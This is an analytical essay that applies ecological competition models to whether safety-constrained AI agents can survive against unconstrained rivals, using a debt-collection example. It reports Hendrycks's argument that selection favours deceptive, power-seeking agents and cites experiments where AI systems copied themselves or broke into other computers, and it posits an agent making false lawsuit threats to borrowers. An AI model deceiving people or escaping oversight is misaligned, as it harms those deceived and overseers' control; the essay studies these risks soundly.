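# Can separate markets keep safety-constrained AI agents in business?

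## What competition between constrained and unconstrained agents means

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. It reads messages, looks things up, writes to people and sometimes moves money. Companies sell such agents to other companies, and several agents often compete for the same job. For example, two agents might write to borrowers who have fallen behind on a loan. A lender hires one of them and pays its developer a share of whatever the agent collects. Both agents send reminders and propose repayment plans. Occasionally, a borrower would pay at once if threatened with a lawsuit that the lender doesn't intend to bring. One agent makes that threat, while the other doesn't because its developer trained it never to make false threats. If the bluffing agent collects $30 of every $100 overdue and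 the honest one collects $27, can the honest agent stay in business?

If every lender looks only at how much an agent collects, it is hard to see how an honest agent could compete with one that bluffs. But some lenders answer to a regulator who fines them for false threats, and some worry about bad press, while others care about neither. The honest agent might lose the market as a whole and still keep the lenders who would rather not bluff. It is an open question whether such separate markets exist and whether they last.

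### The terms

A constrained agent gives up some profitable actions for the sake of safety. The limits may come from its training, its product settings or a contract. An unconstrained agent competes for the same work without those limits. The difference is one of degree, since nearly every commercial agent refuses something. Even a debt-collection agent that bluffs would presumably refuse to threaten a borrower's children. Any comparison between the two kinds is therefore about a particular limit.

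The alignment tax is the disadvantage in performance, speed, price or sales that a constraint imposes on an agent. For the honest debt collector it is $3 in every $30, or 10 per cent of collections. In other cases the tax may be time, when an agent has to wait for a person to approve each payment, or money, when a second model checks everything the first one does.

Relative fitness, written w, is the growth factor of constrained agents in a market divided by that of unconstrained agents. Constrained agents lose market share when w is below 1 and gain it when w is above 1. Suppose lenders spend $100 million a year on each kind, and a year later they spend $120 million on constrained agents and $150 million on unconstrained ones. The growth factors are 1.2 and 1.5, so w is 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8. Spending on constrained agents grew by 20 per cent, but their share of the market fell from 50 to 44 per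 cent. If w stays at 0.8, the ratio of constrained to unconstrained spending shrinks by a fifth every year, and after ten years the constrained agents hold about 10 per cent of the market.

The tax measures only what the constraint costs, while w also reflects what buyers will pay to have it. An agent with a 10 per cent tax can still have a w above 1 if lenders value staying out of court more than the collections they give up.

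A market segment is a group of buyers with its own rules or preferences, within which agents compete for the same spending. Since w depends on the buyers, it can differ between segments. For example, the same constrained debt-collection agent might have a w of 0.8 among lenders who look only at the amount collected and 1.1 among lenders whose regulator reads the messages. Only the second segment is a niche for constrained agents, meaning a set of conditions under which they can compete successfully. A niche depends on what buyers purchase, so praising safety in surveys is not enough to create one.

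### What reproduces, and what can disappear

In biology, fitness is measured by counting offspring. Software has no offspring, but several processes play a similar role. The simplest is deployment, when a satisfied lender runs more copies of the agent or another lender signs up. People also copy parts of an agent, such as its system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) or, if the developer has released them, its weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves). In the simulated market of *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), altered copies of successful agents' prompts replace the agents that go bankrupt. The slowest process is reinvestment, when the developer spends revenue from the agent on sales staff, computing power and training the next model.

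These routes can lead to different outcomes. A rival can quickly copy a good prompt without paying its author, so a way of working can spread while the company that devised it shrinks.

Whether a safety constraint survives is a separate question from whether the agent, product or developer survives. An agent, in the narrow sense, is one configuration working for one buyer, who can switch it off in an afternoon. A product is the line of agents that a developer, the company, sells under one name through successive versions. The constraint is the rule itself, here "make no false threats". A developer that is losing market share can delete the rule in the next update, keep selling the product and prosper. Conversely, a developer can fail after its rivals have adopted the rule or a legislature has written it into law. Only the rule matters to the borrower, so counting the companies that began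 with safety commitments and are still trading would be a poor way to measure whether the commitments survived.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, gave the pessimistic answer in 2023. He began from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: members of a population must vary, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions do not require genes, so they can apply to web browsers or ideas as well as animals.

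Hendrycks argued that AI agents will meet all three conditions for natural selection. There will be many different agents, because users such as armies, banks and households will set them different goals and limits. Later agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers adapt existing models, imitate successful rivals, and reuse architectures and training data even when they train a new model from scratch. And some agents will spread faster than others, because people adopt those that are accurate, cheap and useful, or that merely look useful.

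If one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a laxer company tells its agent only to avoid getting caught, the two agents will behave alike nearly all the time. On the rare occasions when breaking the law would help the company and nobody would notice, only the laxer agent gains. Because the laxer agent has every option the stricter one has, and some more, Hendrycks expected it generally to do better.

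Hendrycks also argued that competition puts pressure on the people who choose which agents to use. Companies and states that hand more decisions to effective agents, with less checking, will beat those that hold back, so even the cautious will be pushed to do the same. This may happen fast, since a new generation of agents can take minutes to make, while a human generation takes decades. He concluded that the most influential agents will tend to deceive, seek power and have weak moral limits, and that careful developers cannot prevent this by building safe agents of their own, because others will build less scrupulous ones that outcompete them. He did not think this was inevitable, because coordination between companies and between states could weaken the competition. He proposed creating institutions to encourage cooperation and working on the motivations of the agents themselves.

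Most of this argument is hard to dispute, but the claim about options is weak. Having more options is purely an advantage only if nobody reacts to the agent having them. An agent that breaks the law whenever it expects to get away with it exposes a lender to legal risk, because it will sometimes be wrong. The lender's insurer and lawyers know this, so the agent with more options may have fewer customers. Hendrycks's remark about looking useful partly answers this objection, because buyers won't pay extra for a scrupulous agent if they can't distinguish it from one that only seems scrupulous. The argument is therefore much stronger where misconduct is hard to see than where somebody checks for it.

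### Natural selection or breeding?

The best-known objection accepts Lewontin's conditions but denies that much follows from them. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that a farmer's herd meets the conditions as fully as a herd of wild deer. Cattle vary, calves resemble their parents, and some animals leave more descendants than others, but the farmer decides which ones do. Without such a chooser, evolution tends to produce selfish creatures, because animals that grab food and protect themselves leave more young. Dog breeders, in contrast, have often killed aggressive animals or kept them from mating, and have produced many meek, obedient breeds. On this view, Hendrycks started from a minimal definition of natural selection that covers both cases, but drew conclusions that hold only where nobody does the choosing.

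Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. AI development scores low on a number of them. Engineers foresee some of the effects of a change instead of waiting for random mutations, and they often replace a design wholesale. Companies also take features from their competitors, so lineages mix in a way that those of mammals do not. Above all, people decide which systems to train, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, which they define by who controls reproduction. An AI system would "go feral" if it began copying itself without human supervision, and they agree with Hendrycks that a contest among such systems would be gravely dangerous.

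Boudry and Friederich say that markets can count as breeding, and cite aviation and nuclear power as industries that grew safer under commercial and national rivalry. Airlines compete on their safety records, and costs following the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich argue that competition need not erode safety, provided that consumer preferences for safety, strict regulation and liability law shape the competitive pressures. They also admit that AI is a harder case, because it has so many uses that regulators cannot list its failures in advance, and because its own engineers do not fully understand how it works.

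In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They are less reassured by it because they doubt that the breeder's position is secure. Farmers select for traits such as milk or wool, which don't affect whether an animal can escape, but developers select for intelligence. More intelligent systems will be better able to deceive people and escape their control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary by Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

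Müller and his co-authors also object that the breeding analogy assumes a single breeder. When developers publish a model's weights, thousands of users can copy and alter the model. A company may first select for docility, but downstream platforms may select for engagement or for getting past filters, and markets may reward an early launch over a safe one. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the longer text behind his 2026 commentary in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Nobody centrally planned medieval crop varieties or dog breeds either, he argues, and having many people with different tastes makes AI systems less likely to all converge on one type. He grants that some users will select for harmful traits, as tobacco companies did with cigarettes, but says the harm in that case came from the pursuit of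 profit and not from blind evolution. He also cites the writer Will Rinehart's observation that models have scored better on alignment tests as competition has increased, which he reads as a sign of domestication.

The exchange continued in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, and that behavioural tests will miss rare catastrophic failures. They added that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes this worse. *Reply to Boudry* also cites experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without explicit prompting, or had broken into other computers to do so. It concedes that evolution had not produced this ability, but argues that it could make an ecosystem scenario possible. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answered that breeders had always judged by outward traits,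 without knowing about genes. That is true, but it does not answer the point about rare failures, because a breeder who misjudges a dog does not risk a catastrophe.

Neither side has defined measurable thresholds for telling the breeder and ecosystem scenarios apart. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, like the distinction but think it is hard to use in governance without such thresholds. At present, two observers could look at the same population of agents and disagree about which scenario they were seeing.

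Much of this dispute matters less to the honest debt collector than it seems to, because it can lose its market even if no rival acquires a drive to survive and dominate. Lenders need only knowingly prefer an agent that collects more. Boudry disputes the prediction that AI systems will acquire such a drive, and he may well be right that human choosers make it unlikely. But he and Friederich also warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, and that breeders have produced fighting dogs, so both sides accept that human selectors can select against restraint. The breeding analogy does show that the outcome depends on what the selectors want, which is why separate markets might keep constrained agents in business. If agents began to copy themselves without anyone buying them, however, careful customers could not protect the constrained ones.

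### Whom a constraint protects

Buyers tend to pay more for constraints that protect themselves than for constraints that protect other people. A lender will gladly pay for an agent that refuses to send the lender's money to an unverified account. The rule against false threats protects the borrower, who has no say in which agent the lender hires, so the lender will probably pay less for it unless a law or a scandal makes harm to the borrower costly for the lender too.

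Aviation fits the pattern because the passengers who buy the tickets also bear the risk, although Boudry and Friederich credit regulators with part of the improvement. But people who live near a reactor don't choose it by buying its electricity, so it would be odd to credit customers with most of the gains in nuclear safety. The same caution applies to the argument that AI is safe because people select it for usefulness. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich and describes AI as selected to please its users, to the point of sycophancy. But selecting an agent to please lenders doesn't by itself make it treat borrowers well.

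## Competitive exclusion and the conditions for stable coexistence

If every lender judges debt-collection agents only by how much they collect, the honest agent loses market share every year. Since the 1930s, ecologists have studied whether a competitor in that position must die out and what would allow it to survive.

### Gause, Hardin and the exclusion principle

The Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in the same container. He added fresh water every day and kept the food supply constant. *Paramecium caudatum* was ahead at first, but *Paramecium aurelia* recovered and drove it extinct. When Gause changed the food and water, *P. caudatum* survived. He published a book on the experiments in 1934, and English ecologists came to speak of "Gause's principle", although he never formulated one.

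The best-known wording of the principle comes from the American biologist Garrett Hardin (1960), who wrote in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* that "complete competitors cannot coexist". He meant that if two populations that don't interbreed live in the same way in the same place, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually displace the other completely. He added that no two real processes run at exactly the same rate, so one population will always multiply faster.

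Hardin illustrated competitive exclusion with an imaginary savings bank that pays one depositor 2 per cent interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined savings reach $2 million, the bank takes half of each depositor's savings. The depositor on 2.01 per cent eventually ends up with all the money. The $2 million limit stands for the finite food and shelter in any habitat.

The result depends on three features of Hardin's bank: both depositors draw on one limited pot, their interest rates never change, and the bank takes the same fraction from a rich depositor as from a poor one. A market works like this if all the agents compete for the same spending, the law and the lenders' preferences stay as they are, and growth doesn't get harder for a type of agent as it becomes more common. Constrained agents might survive if any of these conditions fails.

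Hardin thought that experiments could neither prove nor refute the principle by itself. If two similar species continue to live together, a believer will conclude that they differ in some way nobody has noticed. He admitted that this looked circular, but compared the principle to Newton's first law, which nobody can test alone because every body feels some force. He argued that scientists test a whole model and then decide which part to change. But *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), a reply in *Science* a few months later, warned that such a "trite maxim" might lead people to neglect important evidence.

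The warning applies to AI agents too. Saying that constrained agents survive because they found a niche explains nothing unless there is evidence for the niche other than their survival.

### How long exclusion takes

In a uniform market, w is the same for every lender and in every period. The odds of a constrained agent, meaning the constrained share divided by the unconstrained share, are multiplied by w each period, so after t periods they equal the starting odds times w^t. A fall from a 50 per cent share (odds of 1) to a 1 per cent share (odds of 1/99) therefore takes ln 99 / −ln w periods, which is about 90 for w = 0.95 and about 21 for w = 0.8.

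| w | Share after 10 periods | Periods to reach 10% | Periods to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 47% | 219 | 457 |
| 0.95 | 37% | 43 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 26% | 21 | 44 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 10 | 21 |

All rows start from a 50 per cent share. A period is the time over which one measures w, and the figures mean little without its length. If w = 0.95 describes a month, the constrained agents' share falls to 1 per cent in seven and a half years. If it describes a year, the fall takes most of a century, and lenders and laws probably would not stay the same for that long.

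Hardin's bank is an extreme case of slow exclusion. The two deposits grow by factors of 1.02 and 1.0201 a year, so the depositor with the lower rate would take about 47,000 years to fall from half of the money to 1 per cent. Hardin was thinking of geological time, in which this is quick. Carmel (2017) objects that most attempts to explain coexistence have asked only whether species persist indefinitely, and suggests that the most basic explanation may lie in exclusion itself. If exclusion is slow enough, many species will coexist at any given moment even though some of them are being excluded. A borrower who will be in debt for three years might reasonably care more about the speed of exclusion than about its end point.

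Sales of constrained agents can keep rising while their market share falls. If spending on unconstrained agents grows by half every year and w is 0.95, spending on constrained agents grows from $100 million to about $3.5 billion in ten years. Hardin's poorer depositor would never lose money without the limit on total savings. So constrained developers in a fast-growing market may not notice exclusion for years, perhaps not until total spending levels off.

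### The paradox of the plankton

A small volume of seawater can hold a great many species of plankton. If Hardin's principle held everywhere, the open sea should contain only a few, since they all live on light and a handful of dissolved minerals. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson, who made this puzzle famous, suggested in *The Paradox of the Plankton* (1961) that the species coexist mainly because conditions change with the seasons before any one of them has time to exclude the others.

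Variation in space may also let competing species coexist. One explanation for the diversity of algae in Lake Tahoe is that the water consists of temporary patches, each favouring a different species. The patches last long enough for the favoured species to multiply, but mix again before it can displace the others.

The mathematics behind the principle also has weak points. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, showed that earlier proofs all relied on the very restrictive assumption that growth rates are linear functions. They built a model in which any number of species can coexist on only four resources. A narrower version of the principle still holds. According to Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, species cannot coexist at a stable equilibrium, with no fluctuations, if they outnumber the factors that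 limit them. A limiting factor is anything that affects growth and depends in turn on how many competitors there are, such as food, predators or hiding places.

Lenders' spending alone therefore can't support both kinds of debt-collection agent at a steady equilibrium. Coexistence requires either a second limiting factor or conditions that keep changing in a way that helps whichever kind has become rare.

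Changing conditions alone do not make coexistence stable. Suppose w is 0.95 in an ordinary year, but a scandal over false threats raises it to 1.25 every fifth year. Over five years the odds change by a factor of 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 1.25 = 1.02, so the constrained agents would eventually take the whole market. If the scandal comes only every sixth year, the factor over six years is 0.97, and they would eventually disappear. The scandals can change which type wins, but they don't give either type an advantage when it is rare.

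### Equalizing and stabilizing mechanisms

Ecologists now distinguish two kinds of mechanism that help competitors coexist, following a 2000 review by Peter Chesson that Norris-Tull (2020) quotes at length in *How ecosystems maintain diversity*. Equalizing mechanisms shrink the average fitness gap between competitors. Stabilizing mechanisms make each competitor limit its own growth more than it limits its rival's. Without any stabilizing mechanism, Chesson wrote, equalizing mechanisms "can, at best, slow competitive exclusion".

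A cheaper way to check messages for false threats is an equalizing mechanism, because it reduces the honest agent's losses regardless of how many customers it has. A stabilizing mechanism has to make w depend on market share, so that constrained agents do better when they are rare than when they are common.

*A niche for neutrality* (Adler, HilleRisLambers and Levine, 2007) distinguishes stabilizing mechanisms from fitness differences by plotting a species' growth rate against its share of the community. A stabilizing mechanism makes the line slope downward, and a stronger mechanism makes the slope steeper. If the line is flat, its distance from zero shows the fitness gap. If it is flat at zero, the species are equivalent, and chance alone decides their numbers until only one remains. So even reducing its alignment tax to exactly zero would not by itself protect a developer's agents from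 exclusion, although exclusion could take a very long time.

Fluctuating conditions can stabilize coexistence if competitors have some way to survive the bad years. Chesson's *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance* gives the example of the lottery model, in which long-lived adults hold their territory and the young compete for places that open up when adults die. Debt-collection contracts could work the same way. Suppose that each constrained agent attracts 1.8 times as many new contracts as each unconstrained one in odd years, and half as many in even years. But if every contract lasts only a year, the ratio of constrained to unconstrained agents is multiplied by 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 every two years, and constrained agents eventually disappear.

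If contracts last five years, only a fifth of lenders choose an agent in any year. When constrained agents are rare, their share is multiplied by 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 1.16 in a good year and by 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 in a bad one, or about 1.04 over the two years, so they recover. The same calculation gives 1.09 for unconstrained agents when they are rare, so neither type is lost. Long contracts limit the losses in a bad year to a fifth of the customers, but don't limit the gains in a good year to the same extent. Constrained agents get little of this protection if lenders can switch them off in an afternoon.

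### The invasion test

Whether a competitor can recover when it is rare is something one can calculate. The standard tool is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s. Let C be the number of constrained agents and U the number of unconstrained ones, and measure each as a fraction of the number that would fill the market if the other type didn't exist. Then:

growth rate of C = r × (1 − C − xU)

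growth rate of U = r × (1 − U − yC)

Here r is the growth rate of either type in an empty market. Letting r differ between the types would change the speed of the contest but not the winner. The parameter x is how much an unconstrained agent holds back constrained agents, relative to how much another constrained agent does, and y is how much a constrained agent holds back unconstrained agents, relative to how much another unconstrained agent does.

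Suppose unconstrained agents fill the market, so U = 1, and constrained agents are so few that C is practically 0. The first equation then gives constrained agents a growth rate of r × (1 − x). They spread if x is below 1, meaning that unconstrained agents hold them back less than constrained agents would hold back one another. Likewise, unconstrained agents can spread when rare if y is below 1. If both conditions hold, each type recovers whenever it becomes rare, and the two coexist stably.

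Ecologists usually rewrite x and y as two other quantities. The niche overlap, ρ, is the square root of xy, and measures how far the two types compete for the same things. The fitness ratio, κ, is the square root of y / x, and measures how strong a competitor the constrained type is overall. Substituting these shows that x is ρ / κ and y is ρ × κ. The condition that x is below 1 becomes κ > ρ, and the condition that y is below 1 becomes κ < 1/ρ. So the types coexist if

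ρ < κ < 1/ρ

which is the form that Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, give. In words, the fitness ratio must lie between the niche overlap and its inverse. Chesson explains it by saying that a fitter species harms another only to the extent that they overlap. In his example, with an overlap of 2/3, one species has to be more than 1.5 times as fit as the other to exclude it.

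With an overlap of 0.8, the two types can coexist stably only if the fitness ratio is between 0.8 and 1.25. A constrained type with a ratio of 0.85 persists because its x is 0.94, so it grows at about 6 per cent of r when rare. If either type alone would fill the market with the same number of agents, constrained agents settle at about 16 per cent of the total. A constrained type with a ratio of 0.75 has an x of 1.07, so it shrinks even when rare and is eventually lost, though it would shrink about five times as fast with complete overlap. Broekman (2019) makes the general point that stabilization is necessary for stable coexistence but not sufficient.

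The fitness ratio in this condition is fixed by how the two types compete, while w, which an observer would measure at a particular moment, changes with market share. If the constrained type's fitness ratio is 0.85 and r is 1 per year, its w is about 1.06 when constrained agents are almost absent, exactly 1 when they hold 16 per cent of the market, and about 0.73 when they hold almost all of it. An analyst who measured w when constrained agents held half the market would find it below 1 and might predict that they would disappear, but they would fall to 16 per cent and stay there. So a claim that constrained agents have a niche needs evidence about how they do when few buyers use them.

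Schreiber (2022), in *Does deterministic coexistence theory matter in a finite world*, notes two limits of the invasion test. It assumes that no species does worse simply because it is rare, and nobody knows how well it predicts how long species coexist in real, finite populations. Ecologists call the disadvantage of being rare an Allee effect; for instance, animals may be too thinly spread to find mates. Barabás and colleagues give an example in which two species each need a certain density before they can grow at all. Both fail the invasion test, but they coexist if both start at high density.

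The opposite error can also happen. Three species that compete as in rock-paper-scissors can each invade when rare, yet their numbers may swing more and more widely until they come close to extinction. Since constraints are a matter of degree, a real market holds many types of agent, and a pair of equations is at best a rough guide to it.

### Why a lower alignment tax is not enough

Many proposals for keeping safe AI competitive aim to reduce the alignment tax. If the two types compete for exactly the same things, the overlap is 1, coexistence is possible at only one fitness ratio, and a lower tax can only delay the safe type's exclusion. Raising w from 0.8 to 0.95 increases the time it takes to fall to a 1 per cent share from 21 periods to 90, and raising w to 0.99 increases it to 457. But if the overlap is 0.8, raising the fitness ratio from 0.75 to 0.85 is enough to turn certain exclusion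 into lasting coexistence. The same engineering work therefore helps far more when buyers have some reason to treat the two types differently.

Song and colleagues derived the tax and the overlap from models of species consuming resources, and found that changing one almost always changed the other, in a direction that depended on the details. Developers can therefore probably rarely reduce the two separately. Suppose the honest agent starts at a fitness ratio of 0.75 with an overlap of 0.8, so it is being driven out. Its developer adds a complete log of every message for regulators to inspect. The logs cost money, which lowers the ratio to 0.72, but they attract lenders who had little interest in either agent before, which lowers the overlap to 0.7. The agent is now a weaker competitor overall, but it survives because its fitness ratio is above the overlap. A developer that cared only about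 reducing the tax would have left the logs out.

### Self-limitation in a market

The theory doesn't specify what would make constrained agents limit one another more than unconstrained agents limit them. Plants of one species compete for water because they draw it from the same depth of soil. An extra copy of software doesn't use up anything the other copies need, so any self-limitation has to come from the people around the agent.

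The most obvious source of stable coexistence is a limited supply of lenders who value the constraint. The most anxious lenders buy first, and each later buyer cares less and is harder to persuade. Constrained agents therefore grow quickly when they are rare and more slowly as they spread, while lenders who don't care about the constraint stay with unconstrained agents. The closest parallel in ecology is species that coexist by living in separate habitats.

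Borrowers might also learn to ignore threats. They believe a false threat of a lawsuit because some threats are real. As bluffing agents spread, more borrowers will discover that nothing happens when they ignore a threat, and bluffing will bring in less. This raises w to 1 at most, because once nobody believes any threat, the two kinds of agent collect the same amount. For w to exceed 1, borrowers would have to distrust everything a bluffing company sends them, including its genuine offers, and still be able to recognise the honest company.

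Regulators are a third possibility, and Chesson's chapter is useful here because it covers predators as well as food. A predator that kills a fixed proportion of the dominant species only reduces that species' fitness. But if the predator multiplies as its prey becomes common, it holds the prey back more as the prey spreads, which can stabilize coexistence as separate food supplies do. A fixed chance of a fine for each false threat is like the first predator, and shifts w by the same amount at every market share. An agency that opens more investigations per agent as complaints accumulate is like the second. But real agencies have limited staff, and if bluffing spreads faster than the agency can hire, each bluffing agent runs a smaller risk as bluffing becomes more common.

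Some forces in software markets work against coexistence. A product with many customers has more revenue for training the next version, and more programs connect to it, so it tends to grow faster as it becomes more common. In the equations, this can push the overlap above 1, and then neither type can invade the other. With an overlap of 1.2 and a fitness ratio of 0.9, constrained agents keep a market they already hold but can't enter one their rivals hold. This is the one case in which a modest alignment tax does no lasting harm to an established constrained agent. It also makes the early years of a market unusually important, because the type that gets established first keeps the market. Nobody seems to have measured whether the market for AI agents works this way.

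### Where the comparison with species breaks down

Unlike a losing species of *Paramecium*, a losing agent can turn into its competitor if its developer deletes a rule. The time-to-exclusion table includes only lenders switching from one type of agent to the other. If developers also remove the constraints from agents that are losing, constrained agents will disappear sooner. The reverse can happen just as quickly, since a new law could make every agent on the market honest within a month without any lender changing supplier.

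Another difference is that the resource in a market makes decisions. Unlike the seeds that finches eat, lenders compare agents, read the news and ask their lawyers what might go wrong. They can refuse a new agent before it has harmed anybody, and they can change w for all agents at once by agreeing on an industry standard. Biologists can treat the habitat as fixed during an experiment, but a market segment may exist only because a regulator keeps deciding to enforce a rule.

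These differences affect how far one can trust a forecast from the equations, and I would not put much weight on any particular number of periods. They matter less for the test, because a type that shrinks when it is rare will not recover without outside help, whatever makes up the population and however it reproduces.

Applying the test to real agents means comparing how constrained agents fare where few buyers use them with how they fare where they are common. Ecologists have seldom done the equivalent. By one count, only seven of 323 papers on coexistence published between 1972 and 2009 included a full invasion analysis. Markets may be easier to study in this respect than ecosystems, because contracts have dates and prices, and lenders who change agents can explain why.

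## A model of coexistence across market segments

A limited number of lenders will pay for an honest debt-collection agent. In 1953 the statistician and geneticist Howard Levene published a model that can be used to calculate when these lenders' demand is enough to keep constrained agents in business. He developed it to study whether a species can keep two genetic types if each does better in a different habitat.

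### How the model works

Imagine an insect that lays its eggs on oaks and willows. One type of larva survives better on oak and the other on willow. Each tree can feed only so many larvae, so the number of adults from oaks is the same every year regardless of type, and so is the number from willows. The adults then mix and lay their eggs on both kinds of tree at random.

Levene's organisms carried two copies of each gene. In the mathematically simpler haploid version, each individual has one copy, so it is one type or the other, as an AI agent is. According to Hoekstra's *Sufficient conditions for polymorphism with cyclical selection in a subdivided population* (1978), Gliddon and Strobeck showed in 1975 that two types can persist in this version too.

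In a market, the segments take the place of the trees. Let c be a segment's share of total spending, which stays the same from one period to the next, and let p be the constrained agents' share of the whole market. Every segment starts the period with constrained and unconstrained agents in the proportions p and 1 − p. Spending on constrained agents then grows w times as much as spending on unconstrained ones, so the constrained agents end the period with a share of p·w / (p·w + 1 − p) in that segment. Multiplying by c and adding up the segments gives their new share of the whole market:

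new p = sum over segments of c × p·w / (p·w + 1 − p)

Every segment then starts the next period with the new p. This step represents how success spreads between segments, for example through reinvestment and the copying of prompts. This complete mixing is an extreme assumption. With no mixing, each segment would be a separate uniform market, and constrained agents would take over every segment where w is above 1. Real markets lie somewhere between, and how much leakage a segment can survive is a separate question.

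### When each type can spread

When constrained agents are very rare, p is close to 0, so p·w + 1 − p is close to 1. The formula then reduces to

new p ≈ p × sum of c·w

and constrained agents spread if the sum of c·w exceeds 1. This sum is the average of w across the market, with each segment weighted by its budget.

Now suppose that unconstrained agents are the rare ones, with a share of q = 1 − p. They end the period with a share of q / (p·w + q) in each segment, which is about q / w because p is close to 1 and q is close to 0. Adding up the segments gives

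new q ≈ q × sum of c/w

so unconstrained agents spread if the sum of c/w exceeds 1. The two types coexist stably if both sums exceed 1.

Both types can have the advantage on average. Suppose two segments are the same size, with w = 2 in one and w = 0.5 in the other. The average of w is 1.25, and so is the average of 1/w. A rare type doubles in the segment that favours it and halves in the other, and the doubling adds more than the halving takes away. This holds only while the type is rare, because the segment that favours it has a fixed budget.

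### A worked example

Suppose regulated lenders account for 30 per cent of spending and w is 1.3 among them because their regulator reads the messages. The other 70 per cent comes from an open segment where w is 0.9. The sum of c·w is 0.3 × 1.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 1.02, so constrained agents spread when rare. The sum of c/w is 0.3 / 1.3 + 0.7 / 0.9 = 1.009, so unconstrained agents also spread when rare, and neither type disappears.

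The market settles when constrained agents hold two thirds of it, because at that share their gains in the regulated segment exactly offset their losses in the open one. They start each period with 67 per cent of both segments and end it with 72 per cent of the regulated segment and 64 per cent of the open one, which again averages 67 per cent across the market.

The market returns to this balance slowly. Constrained agents that start with 1 per cent of the market grow by about 2 per cent a period and need about 130 periods to reach a 10 per cent share. If a period is three months, that is more than 30 years.

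If w in the open segment falls from 0.9 to 0.85, the sum of c·w drops to 0.985 and constrained agents die out, even though regulated lenders prefer them as strongly as before. The regulated segment still slows their decline. They take about 230 periods to fall from half the market to 1 per cent, compared with 28 if the whole market were like the open segment.

If w in the open segment rises to 0.95, the sum of c/w drops to 0.968 and the unconstrained agents die out. Setting each sum equal to 1 and solving for the open segment's w gives the exact limits. Constrained agents survive if w is above 0.61 / 0.7 = 0.871, and unconstrained agents survive if it is below 0.91. With these segments, the two types therefore coexist only if buyers in the open segment feel an alignment tax of between about 9 and 13 per cent.

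The upper limit should not worry a borrower, since above it every agent is honest. The lower limit determines whether constrained agents remain at all, and it depends only on the average of w. So a segment that favours constrained agents can keep them in business only if it favours them strongly enough, and spends enough, to make up for what they lose in other segments.

### Why the range is so narrow

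Maynard Smith and Hoekstra (1980), in *Polymorphism in a varied environment*, asked how much the sizes of the habitats could change before Levene's model no longer kept both types. In their example, one type had a 10 per cent advantage in the first of two habitats and a 10 per cent disadvantage in the second. Both types persisted only if the first habitat produced between 50 and 55 per cent of the population. With an advantage of 1 per cent, the range was 50 to 50.5 per cent. They concluded that unless selection is strong, differences between habitats are unlikely to explain much of the variety in nature.

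Hoekstra's version of the conditions helps to explain this. He showed that two types coexist if the arithmetic mean of w across habitats is above 1 and the harmonic mean (the inverse of the average of 1/w) is below 1. So 1 must lie between the two means, which are 1.02 and 0.99 in the example. The gap between them is roughly equal to the variance of w. Halving the distance of every segment's w from 1 cuts the variance to a quarter, so the gap shrinks much faster than the differences between segments.

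The range widens quickly when the regulated segment's preference gets stronger. In the table, that segment still has 30 per cent of spending.

| w in the regulated segment | Constrained agents survive if the open segment's w is above | Unconstrained agents survive if it is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.957 | 0.963 |
| 1.3 | 0.871 | 0.910 |
| 1.6 | 0.743 | 0.862 |
| 2 | 0.571 | 0.824 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.778 |

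If w in the regulated segment is above 1 / 0.3 = 3.33, constrained agents survive whatever happens in the open segment. A w that high would be unusual for a preference, but not for a legal ban that lenders expect the regulator to enforce. With only a mild preference for honest agents, at a w of 1.1, constrained agents can survive only a very small tax elsewhere. In this model, a rule that shuts unconstrained agents out of a segment therefore protects constrained ones far better than buyers' general willingness to pay slightly more for safety.

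Variation over time makes little difference to the width of the range. Hoekstra found that both types persist under broader conditions if fitness varies over time as well as between habitats. Suppose enforcement alternates between strict and lax periods, so that the regulated segment's w alternates between 1.5 and 1.1 while the open segment's w stays the same. The range then runs from 0.874 to 0.916, which is slightly wider than before but slightly less favorable to constrained agents. Maynard Smith and Hoekstra let habitat sizes alternate instead, and found that the range became somewhat narrower.

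### Selling to the right segment

In Levene's model the insects lay their eggs at random, which is much of the reason coexistence is difficult. CSHL Press' *Balancing Selection in a Heterogeneous Environment*, a note that accompanies a textbook on evolution, describes a case in which 75 per cent of each type start out on the plant that suits them. Both types then persist under a wide range of survival rates. They persist even if each survives equally well on both plants, because a rare type faces less competition on the plant it prefers.

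Developers can also choose where to sell. Suppose constrained developers aim half of their sales effort at regulated lenders, and unconstrained developers aim a fifth of theirs. With the same budgets as before and w = 1.3 in the regulated segment, both types now persist for any open-segment w between about 0.06 and 1.23. Constrained developers gain mainly because they meet few rivals in the regulated segment.

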